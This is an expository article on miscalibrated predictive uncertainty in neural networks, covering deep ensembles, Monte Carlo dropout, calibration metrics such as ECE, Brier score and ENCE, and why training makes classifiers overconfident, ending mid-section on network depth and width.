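# Miscalibrated uncertainty in neural networks, and why inputs outside the training data can look only moderately uncertain

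## Predictive uncertainty, calibration and the support of the data

A neural network is a function with many adjustable weights, which a training procedure fits to examples. Most networks can supply both a prediction and a measure of how wrong it may be. This measure may be a probability for the chosen class, a standard deviation around a number, or the disagreement between several networks that learned the same task. Such measures are called predictive uncertainty, and people use them to decide when a person or another system should take over. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss et al., 2017) gives two examples: a car should rely more on its other sensors when its obstacle detector has low confidence, and a diagnosis network should pass control to a doctor when its confidence is low.

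Screening predictions by their uncertainty depends on the uncertainty tracking the error. A network is calibrated when its stated uncertainty matches how often, or by how much, it is wrong, and many networks are miscalibrated even on familiar data. As inputs move further from the training data, the uncertainty may level off at a moderate value that ordinary difficult inputs also receive, while the error keeps growing. Screening will then let these inputs through. The effect has no settled name, and the evidence for it is scattered across work on extrapolation, ensembles, calibration and distribution shift.

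### The forms uncertainty takes

A classifier computes one raw number per class, the logit, and converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each logit and divides it by the sum of the exponentials. The largest probability is the network's confidence. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and fox become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the prediction is "cat" with confidence 0.67. Confidence does not depend on how the remaining third is divided between dog and fox, but entropy, H = −Σ p log p, does. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and greatest when every class has an equal share. In the example it is 1.20 bits, against a maximum of 1.58 for three classes.

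For numerical predictions, a network that minimises squared error returns a single value and no uncertainty at all. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, instead use a network with two outputs, a mean μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and train both by minimising

½ log σ²(x) + (y − μ(x))² / 2σ²(x).

The second term penalizes a small variance wherever the error is large, and the first penalizes a large variance everywhere. The loss at any input is lowest when the variance equals the typical squared error there. The network therefore learns its variances from examples, just as it learns its predictions, and where there are no examples, nothing ties the predicted variance to the actual error.

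The same paper introduced the deep ensemble as a source of uncertainty estimates. A deep ensemble consists of several networks (five is the recommended default), each trained separately on the whole training set, from its own random starting weights and with the data in its own random order. The ensemble averages the networks' predicted probabilities or combines their predicted means and variances. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues got worse results when they trained each network on its own random resample of the data, which contains only about 63% of the distinct examples.

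Monte Carlo dropout estimates uncertainty from the spread of a single network's predictions. Dropout sets randomly chosen units to zero during training to reduce overfitting. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, left it on after training and ran the same input through the network many times. The average of the outputs is the prediction, and their variance, plus a constant for noise, is the uncertainty. Gal and Ghahramani justified this by showing that the passes approximate draws from a Bayesian posterior, a probability distribution over the networks that remain plausible given the data. A survey by Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, still treats deep ensembles as the standard for other methods to match. It describes dropout as a widely used, low-compute baseline that tends to underestimate uncertainty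 far from the training distribution.

### Noise and ignorance

Predictive uncertainty has two origins. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the outcome itself, and more data of the same kind do not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the right model, which more data could reduce. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, set out two ways of separating them. One is the law of total variance. With w for the network's weights,

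Var(y | x) = E_w[Var(y | x, w)] + Var_w(E[y | x, w]).

The first term is the aleatoric part, which is the noise variance predicted by each candidate network, averaged over the candidates. The second is the epistemic part, which is the variance of the candidates' mean predictions. An ensemble approximates the averages over w with averages over its members. Suppose five networks predict tomorrow's river level at 180, 190, 200, 210 and 220 cm, each with a standard deviation of 20 cm. The aleatoric part is 20² = 400 cm², and the epistemic part, the variance of the five means, is 200 cm². The total is 600 cm², a standard deviation of about 24.5 cm.

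For classes, entropy takes the place of variance:

entropy of the averaged prediction = mean entropy of the members + mutual information.

Mutual information here measures how much learning the true class would reduce our uncertainty about which network is right. With two networks and two classes, if both networks output 50/50, the averaged prediction and each member's prediction all have an entropy of 1 bit, so the mutual information is zero. If one outputs 90/10 and the other 10/90, the average is again 50/50 with an entropy of 1 bit, but each member's entropy is only 0.47 bits. The mutual information is the remaining 0.53 bits, which is the epistemic uncertainty. Total entropy is the same in both cases, so it cannot distinguish networks that agree the classes are equally likely from networks that disagree about which class is more likely.

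*Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that the members' own entropy counts as aleatoric because fixing one hypothesis removes the uncertainty about which hypothesis is right. By the same reasoning, a single network with a single output distribution has zero epistemic uncertainty, however unfamiliar the input.

Separating epistemic uncertainty from total uncertainty can help identify where data are scarce. Depeweg and colleagues fitted a Bayesian neural network to 750 noisy synthetic points in three clusters along a line. Epistemic uncertainty rose in the gaps between the clusters, but total uncertainty did not identify those gaps. In another of their tests, a simulated control problem called wet-chicken, the data were scarcest in one corner of the state space, but epistemic uncertainty peaked in another, where the dynamics were harder to learn. So even when epistemic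 uncertainty works as intended, it does not measure distance from the data.

What counts as noise depends on the model. In *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026) give the example of a die roll, which is random for a coarse model but deterministic for one that tracks the physics in enough detail. The entropy formula also has a weakness, which Gillis and Trappenberg report from work by Wimmer and colleagues. Ensemble members can disagree and still produce little mutual information if each spreads its probability widely. Two networks with outputs of 60/40 and 40/60 favour different classes, yet the epistemic part of their uncertainty is only 0.03 bits.

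A third reservation, which matters most for unfamiliar inputs, is that the members of a deep ensemble differ only through their random starting weights and the randomness of training, as *Trust Me, I Know the Way* (2025) notes. Haußmann and colleagues list this variation as one of four sources of epistemic uncertainty, along with which data happened to be available, a family of models that cannot express the truth, and use of the model outside the domain where its training data are informative. An ensemble's spread directly samples the variation from starting weights and training, but whether it also reflects the uncertainty from use outside that domain is an empirical question.

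### Calibration

Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration for a classifier as

P(correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

If a classifier is calibrated, we should expect 80 of every 100 predictions it makes with confidence 0.8 to be right. For numerical predictions, the nearest equivalent is coverage, which means that 90% prediction intervals should contain the true value 90% of the time. Researchers can't verify calibration exactly from a finite sample, so they use approximations such as the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of predictions with similar confidence.

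The probability in the definition is an average over some distribution of inputs and outcomes, so calibration is always relative to that distribution. A network can satisfy the definition perfectly on the data its developers tested and still be badly wrong on inputs that those data never include.

A perfectly calibrated model can also be useless. Suppose it rains on 30% of days in some town, and a model predicts "no rain" every day with confidence 0.7. It is right on 70% of days, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts don't help distinguish rainy days from dry ones. Haußmann and colleagues note more generally that a forecaster can achieve perfect calibration with overly diffuse forecasts that have no practical value. A model can also be accurate but poorly calibrated. If a classifier is always right but always reports a confidence of 0.6, its confidence is 40 percentage points below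 its accuracy. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues accordingly treat calibration and accuracy as separate concerns.

In a town where it rains on half the days, the rain model would still predict "no rain" with confidence 0.7, but it would be right only half the time. It would be overconfident there even though its confidence is moderate, and its output would be the same as before.

### Distribution and support

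A distribution describes how often each kind of input occurs, and its support is the region of inputs with non-zero probability. New data can differ from the training data in either respect. For example, a network might be trained on thirty years of records to predict river levels from rainfall. A wetter decade brings more of the heavy-rain days already in the records, so the frequencies change but the network has trained on similar inputs. A storm with twice the rainfall of any recorded day lies outside the support, where the data do not constrain the prediction. A new dam is a different case, because it changes the river level that follows from the same rainfall. The term "out-of-distribution" covers all three cases, so it is too coarse here.

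The strict definition of support is hard to apply. A normal distribution has positive density at every number, so no number lies outside its support. In practice, we also have only a finite sample from the training distribution. A natural substitute for the support is the convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains all the training examples. For points on a sheet of paper, this is the region inside a rubber band stretched around them. Prediction is then called interpolation inside the hull and extrapolation outside it.

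In high dimensions, the convex hull of the training data is a poor substitute for its support. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argue from theory and experiment in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that above about 100 dimensions a new sample almost surely falls outside the hull, even one from the same source as the training data. *Over-parameterization* (2022) finds that image classification requires significant extrapolation even in a 64-dimensional feature space.

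*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) explains this partly by the fact that nearly all of the volume of a high-dimensional shape lies near its boundary. A square shrunk to 90% of its side length keeps 81% of its area, but a 100-dimensional cube shrunk the same way keeps less than 0.003% of its volume. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) adds a simpler reason for small datasets. When there are more dimensions than examples, the hull is flat, like a line segment in a room, and a new point will almost never land on it.

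Since classifiers do well on test images that all fall outside the hull, the hull cannot be the boundary of the region where predictions are trustworthy. *Over-parameterization* describes this extrapolation as significant yet limited, which suggests that ordinary test images are outside the hull but not far from it. In practice, then, the support is the region near training examples. This leaves open how near an input must be and how to measure distance, since two photographs of the same dog can differ in almost every pixel. The boundary is a matter of degree, but the storm with twice the record rainfall is beyond it by any reasonable measure.

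### Moderate uncertainty

Predictive uncertainty is commonly used to flag unfamiliar inputs or to withhold predictions that are likely to be wrong. Gillis and Trappenberg observe that both uses put a threshold on an uncertainty score. Such a threshold can also define "moderate" uncertainty. It can be set at, say, the 95th percentile of scores for a large set of inputs that lie inside the support but were not used in training. An out-of-support input then has moderate uncertainty if its score falls within the range of those ordinary inputs, so that the threshold does not flag it.

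Suppose the river network's predicted standard deviation is 24 cm at the 60th percentile of familiar days and 60 cm at the 95th. For the record storm, the network also outputs a standard deviation of 24 cm, but its prediction is two metres too low, an error of more than eight standard deviations. The alarm does not go off, and lowering its threshold enough to catch the storm would also flag about 40% of familiar days.

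The storm's score, at the 60th percentile, is misleading because the prediction's error is much larger than the errors on ordinary days with that score. If the error were typical of those days, the score would be right and letting the prediction through would be sensible.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues write that a network should give high uncertainty on inputs far from its training data, which is the hope behind most methods. But Haußmann and colleagues write that whether the reported uncertainty actually rises depends on the method, since most procedures are calibrated only for test data from the same distribution as the training data.

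The better-known failure is high confidence on inputs far from the training data. Gal and Ghahramani illustrate it with a sketch of a two-class problem in which such a point gets probability 1 for one class. They also trained networks on atmospheric carbon dioxide readings from Mauna Loa in Hawaii and asked for predictions well beyond the training period. With ordinary dropout, the network confidently predicted a senseless value. With Monte Carlo dropout, the value was still senseless but had a band of uncertainty around it. The band was less visible for a network built from tanh units, and they drew it at eight standard deviations instead of the two used for the other models.

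A confidence threshold misses both confident errors and moderately uncertain ones, but confident errors are easier to find afterwards because an engineer can sort the wrong predictions by confidence and look at the top of the list. Moderately uncertain errors are in the middle, mixed with errors on familiar but difficult inputs, and a confidence of 0.65 on an image unlike the training data can easily be mistaken for appropriate caution.

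## How calibration is measured

One prediction can't show whether a confidence of 0.65 was appropriate, because the prediction is either right or wrong. Researchers therefore run the network on many labelled examples that it did not train on, group the predictions by their predicted uncertainty, and compare each group's uncertainty with its errors. The same network can look well or poorly calibrated depending on how they group the predictions and combine the differences across groups.

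### Reliability diagrams and the expected calibration error

Suppose a classifier labels 100 test images and only ever reports a confidence of 0.9 or 0.6.

| Confidence | Predictions | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 48 | 0.80 | 0.10 too confident |
| 0.6 | 40 | 26 | 0.65 | 0.05 not confident enough |

A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence. This classifier outputs only two confidence values, 0.9 and 0.6, so its diagram has two points. Both would lie on the diagonal if it were perfectly calibrated, but the point for 0.9 lies below and the point for 0.6 lies above. A real network outputs a slightly different confidence for almost every image, so most points would represent a single image and have an accuracy of 0 or 1. Analysts therefore divide the confidence scale into bins, often 10 or 15 of equal width, and plot each bin's accuracy against its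 mean confidence.

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average vertical distance between the points and the diagonal, with each bin b counting in proportion to its number of predictions n_b:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) · |accuracy(b) − confidence(b)|.

In the example, the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. ECE is the most popular measure of calibration, according to *h-calibration* (2025), and has several variants. One squares the gaps before averaging and then takes the square root, which gives 0.084 here. Using a higher power, with the matching root, never lowers the value, according to *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025). As the power increases, the value approaches the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin, or 0.10 in the example. *Socrates Loss* (2026) omits this measure because a bin with very few predictions can determine the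 result.

If we put all 100 predictions into one bin, the mean confidence is 0.78 and the accuracy is 0.74. The ECE falls to 0.04 because the underconfidence at 0.6 partly cancels the overconfidence at 0.9. Pooling familiar inputs with inputs from outside the support can hide calibration errors in the same way.

Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, proved that averaging within bins can make the binned calibration error lower than the true error, but never higher. They also showed that, for any choice of bins, there is a data distribution on which the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49. In each bin, some predictions are much too high and others are much too low, in equal measure, so their errors cancel.

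They found a milder version of the effect in practice. They took an image classifier that was 64.3% accurate on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and recalibrated it on 20,000 images. They used another 5,000 images to choose the bins and 25,000 more to measure the calibration error. The error appeared to be about 0.02 with 15 bins, but was at least twice as high with finer bins.

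### Sampling noise

Finer bins make the measured accuracy noisier, because each contains fewer predictions. Suppose a perfectly calibrated classifier reports a confidence of 0.8 for ten images. It may get seven, eight or nine of them right, and the average gap between its accuracy and 0.8 is about 0.10. With 1,000 images, the average gap is about 0.01. ECE counts gaps in both directions as positive, so this noise doesn't average out across bins. A calibrated network will therefore appear miscalibrated if the bins are small enough. Wide bins have the opposite effect of biasing the measured error downwards, and the analyst usually can't tell which bias is larger.

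Part of the upward bias is easy to remove. When an analyst squares the gaps, noise adds about 1/n per bin, or B/n for B bins. Meteorologists developed a correction that subtracts an estimate of the noise from each bin:

debiased squared error = Σ_b (n_b / n) · [(confidence(b) − accuracy(b))² − accuracy(b)(1 − accuracy(b)) / (n_b − 1)].

In the example, the uncorrected sum is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.0025 = 0.007. The correction reduces it to 0.003, so more than half of the measured squared error is what we would expect from chance. The group at 0.6 contributes a negative amount to the corrected sum because its gap of 0.05 is smaller than the typical noise for 40 predictions.

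Kumar and colleagues proved that, with B bins, the debiased estimator needs a number of examples proportional to √B to come within 50% of the true squared calibration error, while the uncorrected estimator needs a number proportional to B. The guarantee requires every bin to receive a large enough share of the predictions. Equal-width bins often don't, so Kumar and colleagues recommend adaptive bins, whose boundaries give each bin the same number of predictions. The guarantee covers only classifiers that output one value per bin. For a classifier with continuous outputs, debiasing corrects for sampling noise, but overconfidence and underconfidence within a bin can still cancel out.

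When a model's outputs fill an interval, no estimator can measure its calibration error accurately for every data distribution. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) states this known result precisely. If the interval surrounds a value c, then for every estimator there is a data distribution on which its average estimate differs from the true squared calibration error by at least c(1 − c)/2. At c = 0.5 that is 0.125, however large the sample. This is because accuracy could jump up and down between the confidences that occur in a finite sample, and the sample would not show it.

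The rankECE measure avoids bins. It sorts the predictions by confidence, subtracts confidence from outcome for each, multiplies each difference by its neighbour's and averages the products. Neighbours have nearly the same confidence but independent outcomes, so the noise cancels on average, leaving the squared gap between confidence and accuracy. On average rankECE never exceeds the true squared error, and it is zero only for a perfectly calibrated model. It also comes close to the true value if accuracy varies smoothly with confidence. This is plausible for most trained classifiers, but nobody can verify it from the sample.

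The part of the guarantee that needs no assumptions is loose. With 10,000 predictions, it places the estimate of squared calibration error within about 0.03 of its expected value with 95% probability. A squared error of 0.03 corresponds to a calibration error of about 0.17, far more than the difference between 0.02 and 0.04 in the ImageNet experiment.

### Classes other than the top one

ECE as described here, also called top-label calibration error, uses only the probability of the predicted class. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a diagnosis system that reports a 50% chance of a benign tumour, a 10% chance of an aggressive cancer and a 40% chance of some other condition. Top-label calibration covers only the 50%, though the patient's treatment may depend on the 10%.

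Classwise calibration error, also called marginal calibration error, treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. For each class, it compares the predicted probability with how often that class occurs among inputs given the same probability. It then combines the squared differences, weighting each class by its importance. An error of zero means that every class probability is right on average, but the full list of probabilities may still be wrong when taken together.

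With 1,000 classes, the average class probability is only 0.001, so nearly all the terms in a classwise score are tiny, and a plain average mostly reflects classes to which the network gives almost no probability. Some versions therefore count only probabilities above a threshold, as *h-calibration* explains. The choice of threshold can also change the result.

### Distance from calibration

Although binning can make ECE too small, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2022), in *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration*, argue that exact ECE can be far too large. In their example, two inputs, a and b, are equally common, and the outcome is always 0 for a and always 1 for b. A model that outputs 0.5 for both is perfectly calibrated. If it instead outputs 0.499 for a and 0.501 for b, the ECE rises from 0 to 0.499, because each output now differs from its outcome by 0.499. With equal-width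 bins, an odd number of bins puts both outputs in the middle bin, where the gaps cancel, while an even number separates them and leaves the ECE at 0.499.

Błasiok and colleagues propose a different target, the distance from calibration. This is the smallest average change to a model's outputs that would make it perfectly calibrated:

dCE(f) = min over calibrated models g of E|f(x) − g(x)|.

In the example, the distance is 0.001, because moving both outputs back to 0.5 is enough to make the model calibrated. Computing the distance generally requires knowing the inputs, but most calibration measures use only predictions and outcomes. The paper identifies three such measures that are small whenever the distance is small and large whenever it is large. ECE fails the first requirement, and binned ECE fails the second.

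The smooth calibration error gives each confidence v a weight w(v) between −1 and 1 and averages w(v)(y − v), where y is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. The error is the largest average possible when the weights change no faster than the confidence. In the example with 100 images, unrestricted weights of −1 at 0.9 and +1 at 0.6 would give 0.08, the ordinary ECE. A constant weight of −1 would give 0.04, the result with a single bin. Since 0.9 and 0.6 are 0.3 apart, their weights may differ by at most 0.3. The best choice is −1 and −0.7, which gives 0.06 − 0.014 = 0.046. Opposite errors can therefore cancel at similar confidences but largely not at very different ones.

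The Laplace kernel calibration error multiplies the two values of y − v in every pair of predictions, gives more weight to pairs with similar confidence, and takes the square root of the average. With the weight exp(−|u − v|) for confidences u and v, the result in the example is 0.047. The more common Gaussian kernel does not have the same guarantee.

Interval calibration error is the smallest value, over all sets of bins, of binned ECE plus the width of the widest bin. For any fixed set of bins, this sum is an upper bound on the distance from calibration, so Błasiok and colleagues advise adding the bin width to binned ECE. With ten equal bins, the 0.08 in the example becomes a bound of 0.18, of which 0.10 is bin width.

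The smooth error also gives only weak guarantees in the worst case. It lies within a factor of two of the smallest distance compatible with the predictions and outcomes, but the true distance can be as large as four times the square root of that smallest distance. A smooth error of 0.01 therefore guarantees only that the true distance is below 0.57. Any measure that uses only predictions and outcomes provably leaves a quadratic gap like this.

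They recommend the kernel and interval measures for practical use. *V-ECE* (2026) objects that kernel and smooth errors are new metrics and do not estimate the calibration error. It adds that existing estimators of the calibration error don't guarantee an upper or lower bound. Chatterjee and Barber also target the calibration error.

In the two-input example, a user who acts on the stated probability loses almost nothing by receiving 0.501 instead of 0.5, which favours the distance. ECE reflects how far the observed frequency at each exact output is from the stated probability. The distance seems to be the better guide to whether people can use a network's outputs as they are, and ECE the better guide to how much recalibration could improve them.

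### The Brier score and log loss

Scoring rules avoid bins by giving each prediction its own score. Let p_i be the confidence of prediction i, and let y_i be 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. The two usual scores are

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (p_i − y_i)²,

log loss = −(1/n) Σ [y_i ln p_i + (1 − y_i) ln(1 − p_i)].

For several classes, the Brier score sums the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the outcomes over all the classes, and the log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the true class. Lower is better for both. The log loss penalizes confident errors much more heavily. With two classes, a wrong prediction with confidence 0.99 has a log loss of 4.6, twice that of one with confidence 0.9, while the Brier score, if computed for just one of the classes, rises only from 0.81 to 0.98.

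The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. If an event has probability q and the forecaster states p, the expected Brier score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest at p = q. Any other forecast raises the expected score by (p − q)².

The classifier in the example has a Brier score of 0.194 and a log loss of 0.588. Allan Murphy, a meteorologist, showed in 1973 how to split the Brier score into three parts. With groups k of identical forecasts p_k, the observed frequency o_k in each group and the overall frequency o,

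Brier score = Σ (n_k/n)(p_k − o_k)² − Σ (n_k/n)(o_k − o)² + o(1 − o).

The first term, reliability, is the squared calibration error, so a lower value is better despite its name. The second, resolution, measures how far the groups differ in their actual outcomes. The third, uncertainty, depends only on the data. In the example:

- Reliability is 0.6 × 0.10² + 0.4 × 0.05² = 0.0070.
- Resolution is 0.6 × (0.80 − 0.74)² + 0.4 × (0.65 − 0.74)² = 0.0054.
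- Uncertainty is 0.74 × 0.26 = 0.1924.

The total is 0.0070 − 0.0054 + 0.1924 = 0.1940, as before. A classifier that gave every prediction a confidence of 0.74 would have no calibration error and no resolution, so its score would be 0.1924. That is slightly better than the original classifier's score, because the original's miscalibration adds 0.0070 while its ability to tell easier images from harder ones subtracts only 0.0054. If we changed the original's confidences from 0.9 and 0.6 to 0.80 and 0.65, the reliability term would be zero and the score would fall to 0.1870.

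ECE can't make this comparison because it is zero for the constant classifier. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a guide for practitioners, lists this among ECE's faults and recommends using the parts of a proper score instead, with reliability diagrams as the main visual check. This is good advice for comparing whole forecasts. But the guide misleadingly describes the calibration part of the Brier score as free of binning. That part is the squared calibration error, so the impossibility result that Chatterjee and Barber describe applies to it when confidences are continuous. The calibration part is also zero for the constant classifier, like ECE.

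A poor total score does not necessarily mean poor calibration. Someone who gives a fair coin a 50% chance of heads is perfectly calibrated but has a Brier score of 0.25, where 0 is best. For this reason, Błasiok and colleagues do not count proper scores as calibration measures.

### Intervals and quantiles

For numerical predictions, the simplest check is the coverage of the stated intervals. If a network predicts river levels and its 95% intervals contain the true level on only 90 of 100 days, the intervals are probably too narrow. Haußmann and colleagues caution that coverage can be correct at one confidence level and wrong at others. Coverage is also an average over inputs, so correct coverage overall does not imply correct coverage for any particular kind of day.

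Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, extended the check to every level. Their networks output a full probability distribution for each input, from which one can read off quantiles. For example, the outcome should fall below the stated 95% quantile in 95% of cases. The general condition, quantile calibration, is

P(Y ≤ stated p-quantile) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

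To test quantile calibration, researchers choose several levels p_j, count the share of outcomes below the stated quantile at each level, and plot the shares against the levels. The calibration error is the sum of the squared differences between the shares and the levels. If only 80 of 100 outcomes fall below the stated 95% quantiles, that level adds (0.95 − 0.80)² = 0.0225 to the error. Quantile calibration also guarantees correct average coverage for the interval between any two quantiles. On eight standard datasets, the calibration errors of deep ensembles ranged from 0.027 to 0.242. The same method can be well calibrated on one dataset and poorly calibrated on another, even when the test examples come from the same source as the training data.

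But stated uncertainties can pass this test without containing any information about the errors. *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks* (Levi, Gispan and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which every outcome comes from the same normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For each input, the model outputs a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails. Its width is the absolute value of another standard normal variable, drawn independently of the outcome. The outcome divided by this width has a standard Cauchy distribution, so exactly a share p of the outcomes falls below the stated p-quantiles. The model is perfectly quantile calibrated, yet a wide stated distribution does not indicate a larger error than a narrow one.

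The flaw comes from averaging over the whole dataset, which lets intervals that are too wide offset others that are too narrow. This matters a great deal for screening because screening decisions depend on individual predictions.

### Stated variance and actual error

Levi and colleagues replaced quantile calibration with a condition on each level of stated uncertainty. Among all inputs with a stated variance of σ², the mean squared error should be σ². To check this, they sort the test cases by stated standard deviation and divide them into N equal bins. In each bin j they compare the root mean stated variance, RMV, with the root mean squared error, RMSE. A plot of one against the other is the numerical counterpart of a reliability diagram, and the expected normalised calibration error (ENCE) summarises it:

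ENCE = (1/N) Σ_j |RMV(j) − RMSE(j)| / RMV(j).

The random widths in the Cauchy example would fail this test, since the actual error would be the same in every bin. But the test uses only the variance, so it can't detect when a stated distribution has the right variance but the wrong shape.

Physicists often work with the pull, z = error / stated standard deviation. If the uncertainties are right and the errors are normal, the pulls have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Haußmann and colleagues note that a different mean indicates bias and a different width indicates wrong uncertainties, while heavy tails may only mean that the errors are not normal. A common summary is the mean of z², which should equal 1. *Negative impact of heavy-tailed uncertainty and error distributions* (2024) prefers this to the variance of z when the stated uncertainty is meant to cover systematic errors as well as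 random ones. It also links the mean of z² to the log loss of a normal forecast with stated deviation σ:

log loss = ½ (mean z² + mean ln σ² + ln 2π).

Apart from the constant, this is the training loss of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, averaged over the test cases.

A mean z² of 1 can hide large errors in the predicted uncertainty when overestimates and underestimates cancel. Suppose the river network predicts a standard deviation of 40 cm on half the days and 10 cm on the other half. If its RMSE is 17.9 cm on the first half and 13.4 cm on the second, the mean z² is 0.2 on the first half, 1.8 on the second, and 1 overall. With normal errors, the 95% intervals would contain nearly 100% of the outcomes in the first half and 86% in the second. Overall coverage would be 93%, which looks like a minor shortfall. ENCE with one bin for each half is 0.45, which indicates serious miscalibration.

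Even ENCE can miss miscalibration when the stated uncertainty is the same for every input. Suppose the network states 20 cm every day, but its RMSE is 8.9 cm in the dry season and 26.8 cm in the wet season. The mean z² is again 0.2 in one half, 1.8 in the other and 1 overall. Sorting by stated uncertainty cannot separate the seasons, so ENCE is zero. The analyst has to group the days by some property of the input instead. *Calibration in Machine Learning Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) does this for predictions about molecules. It plots pulls against stated uncertainty, molecular mass and chemical composition, and tracks the mean of z² in a sliding window. A trend along an input property shows that the stated uncertainty does not change with that property in the way the errors do. The method works only for properties that the analyst thinks to examine and that vary in the test data.

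### Sharpness and the choice of measure

A model that issues the long-run distribution of river levels every day is quantile calibrated but as useless as the rain model that always predicts "no rain". Forecasters therefore also want sharpness, which means narrow stated distributions. Kuleshov and colleagues measure it by the average stated variance, and the *Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models* (2026) uses the average interval width. Forecasters usually aim to make forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated, a principle that *Calibrated and Sharp Uncertainties in Deep Learning via Density Estimation* (2021) credits to Tilmann Gneiting and colleagues. Calibration is essential here because sharpness depends only on the stated uncertainty, so any network can become sharper by understating it.

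A network can also have an ENCE of zero while predicting the same standard deviation for every input. Levi and colleagues therefore report the spread of the predicted standard deviations, divided by their mean, alongside ENCE. This ratio is 0.6 in the first river example and zero in the second, which would at least alert an analyst that the network in the second example predicts the same standard deviation every day.

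Researchers disagree on which measure to use for numerical predictions. Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration*, compared 13 metrics on 26 datasets and found that they often gave conflicting results, even about whether the same recalibration had helped. Some conflict is unavoidable, since log loss also rewards accuracy while coverage does not, but it still makes it possible to report only the metrics that show an improvement. Wibbeke and colleagues found ENCE and the coverage width-based criterion (CWC) the most dependable. An earlier comparison of four metrics on four synthetic datasets favoured the quantile score of Kuleshov and colleagues.

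CWC combines coverage and sharpness in one number. If coverage reaches its target λ, CWC equals the average interval width as a fraction of the range of the outcomes. If coverage is below λ, CWC multiplies that width by 1 + exp(η(λ − coverage)), where the user chooses η. This factor is about 2 when coverage is just below λ, so a single test case can roughly double the score.

*A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025) cites work by Pernot which found that outliers can distort ENCE and that, for well-calibrated models, ENCE grows with the square root of the number of bins. This growth again comes from sampling noise. With 1,500 test cases and normal errors, a perfectly calibrated network would have an ENCE of about 0.06 with 15 bins and about 0.11 with 60. ENCE values from two studies are therefore comparable only if the studies used the same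 number of bins and similar numbers of test cases.

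## Why trained networks report the wrong confidence on familiar data

Most classifiers learn by minimising the log loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the true class. The log loss depends on confidence as well as correctness, so it can keep falling after the network has classified every training example correctly.

With two classes, p depends only on the margin m, which is the logit of the true class minus the logit of the other:

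p = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)), loss = ln(1 + e^(−m)).

The prediction is right whenever the margin m is positive. Suppose every training example has a margin of 2, and further training doubles the last layer's weights, raising every margin to 4. Confidence rises from 0.88 to 0.98 and the loss falls from 0.127 to 0.018, while accuracy stays at 100%. Larger margins would always lower the loss further, but progress slows because the slope of the loss is −(1 − p), which is −0.12 at a margin of 2 and −0.02 at a margin of 4.

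This extra confidence does no harm on the training data, since a network that is always right should be confident. But the same network might get 10% of new images wrong, with margins of the same size but the opposite sign.

| Size of margin | Confidence | Accuracy on new images | Training loss | Loss on new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.127 | 0.327 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.018 | 0.418 |

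The doubling made a nearly calibrated network overconfident. The loss on new images would be lowest at a margin of 2.2, where confidence is 0.90, but the training loss has no minimum at that margin. *Simulation-based inference via telescoping ratio estimation for trawl processes* (2025) gives the same explanation for overconfident classifiers in statistical inference. Extreme outputs minimise the loss on a finite sample that the network can separate perfectly, while the true probabilities minimise the loss over the whole distribution.

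Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026) observed this split in *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, where they trained a small network with two hidden layers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Training with the Muon optimiser made the margins on the training images unusually large. The ECE on those images fell almost to zero, but it stayed high on test images because the network gave its wrong predictions very high confidence.

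They also proved that with K classes the binned ECE is at most (K − 1) times the average of e^(−m), where m is the smallest margin within a short distance of the input. If all these margins on the training set are 10, the bound for ten classes is 0.0004. But if 10% of the test images have a margin of −2, the bound is above 6, which is uninformative because ECE cannot exceed 1. So the theorem explains why networks become well calibrated on their training data, but it guarantees almost nothing about new data once the network makes a fair number of errors.

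### Depth, width and weight decay

Guo and colleagues drew wide attention to overconfidence in 2017. They trained classifiers on six image and four document datasets and measured expected calibration error (ECE) with 15 bins. On most of the datasets, ECE was between 0.04 and 0.10. They were surprised by the contrast between two networks on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. LeNet, a five-layer design from the 1990s, had an ECE of 0.049, while a 110-layer ResNet was more accurate but had an ECE of 0.165. On the easier CIFAR-10, their ECEs were much closer, at 0.030 and 0.046.

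To look for causes, they varied one feature of a network at a time:

- Depth: ECE grew substantially as they added layers to a ResNet with 64 filters per layer.
- Width: ECE also grew as they added filters to a ResNet with 14 layers.
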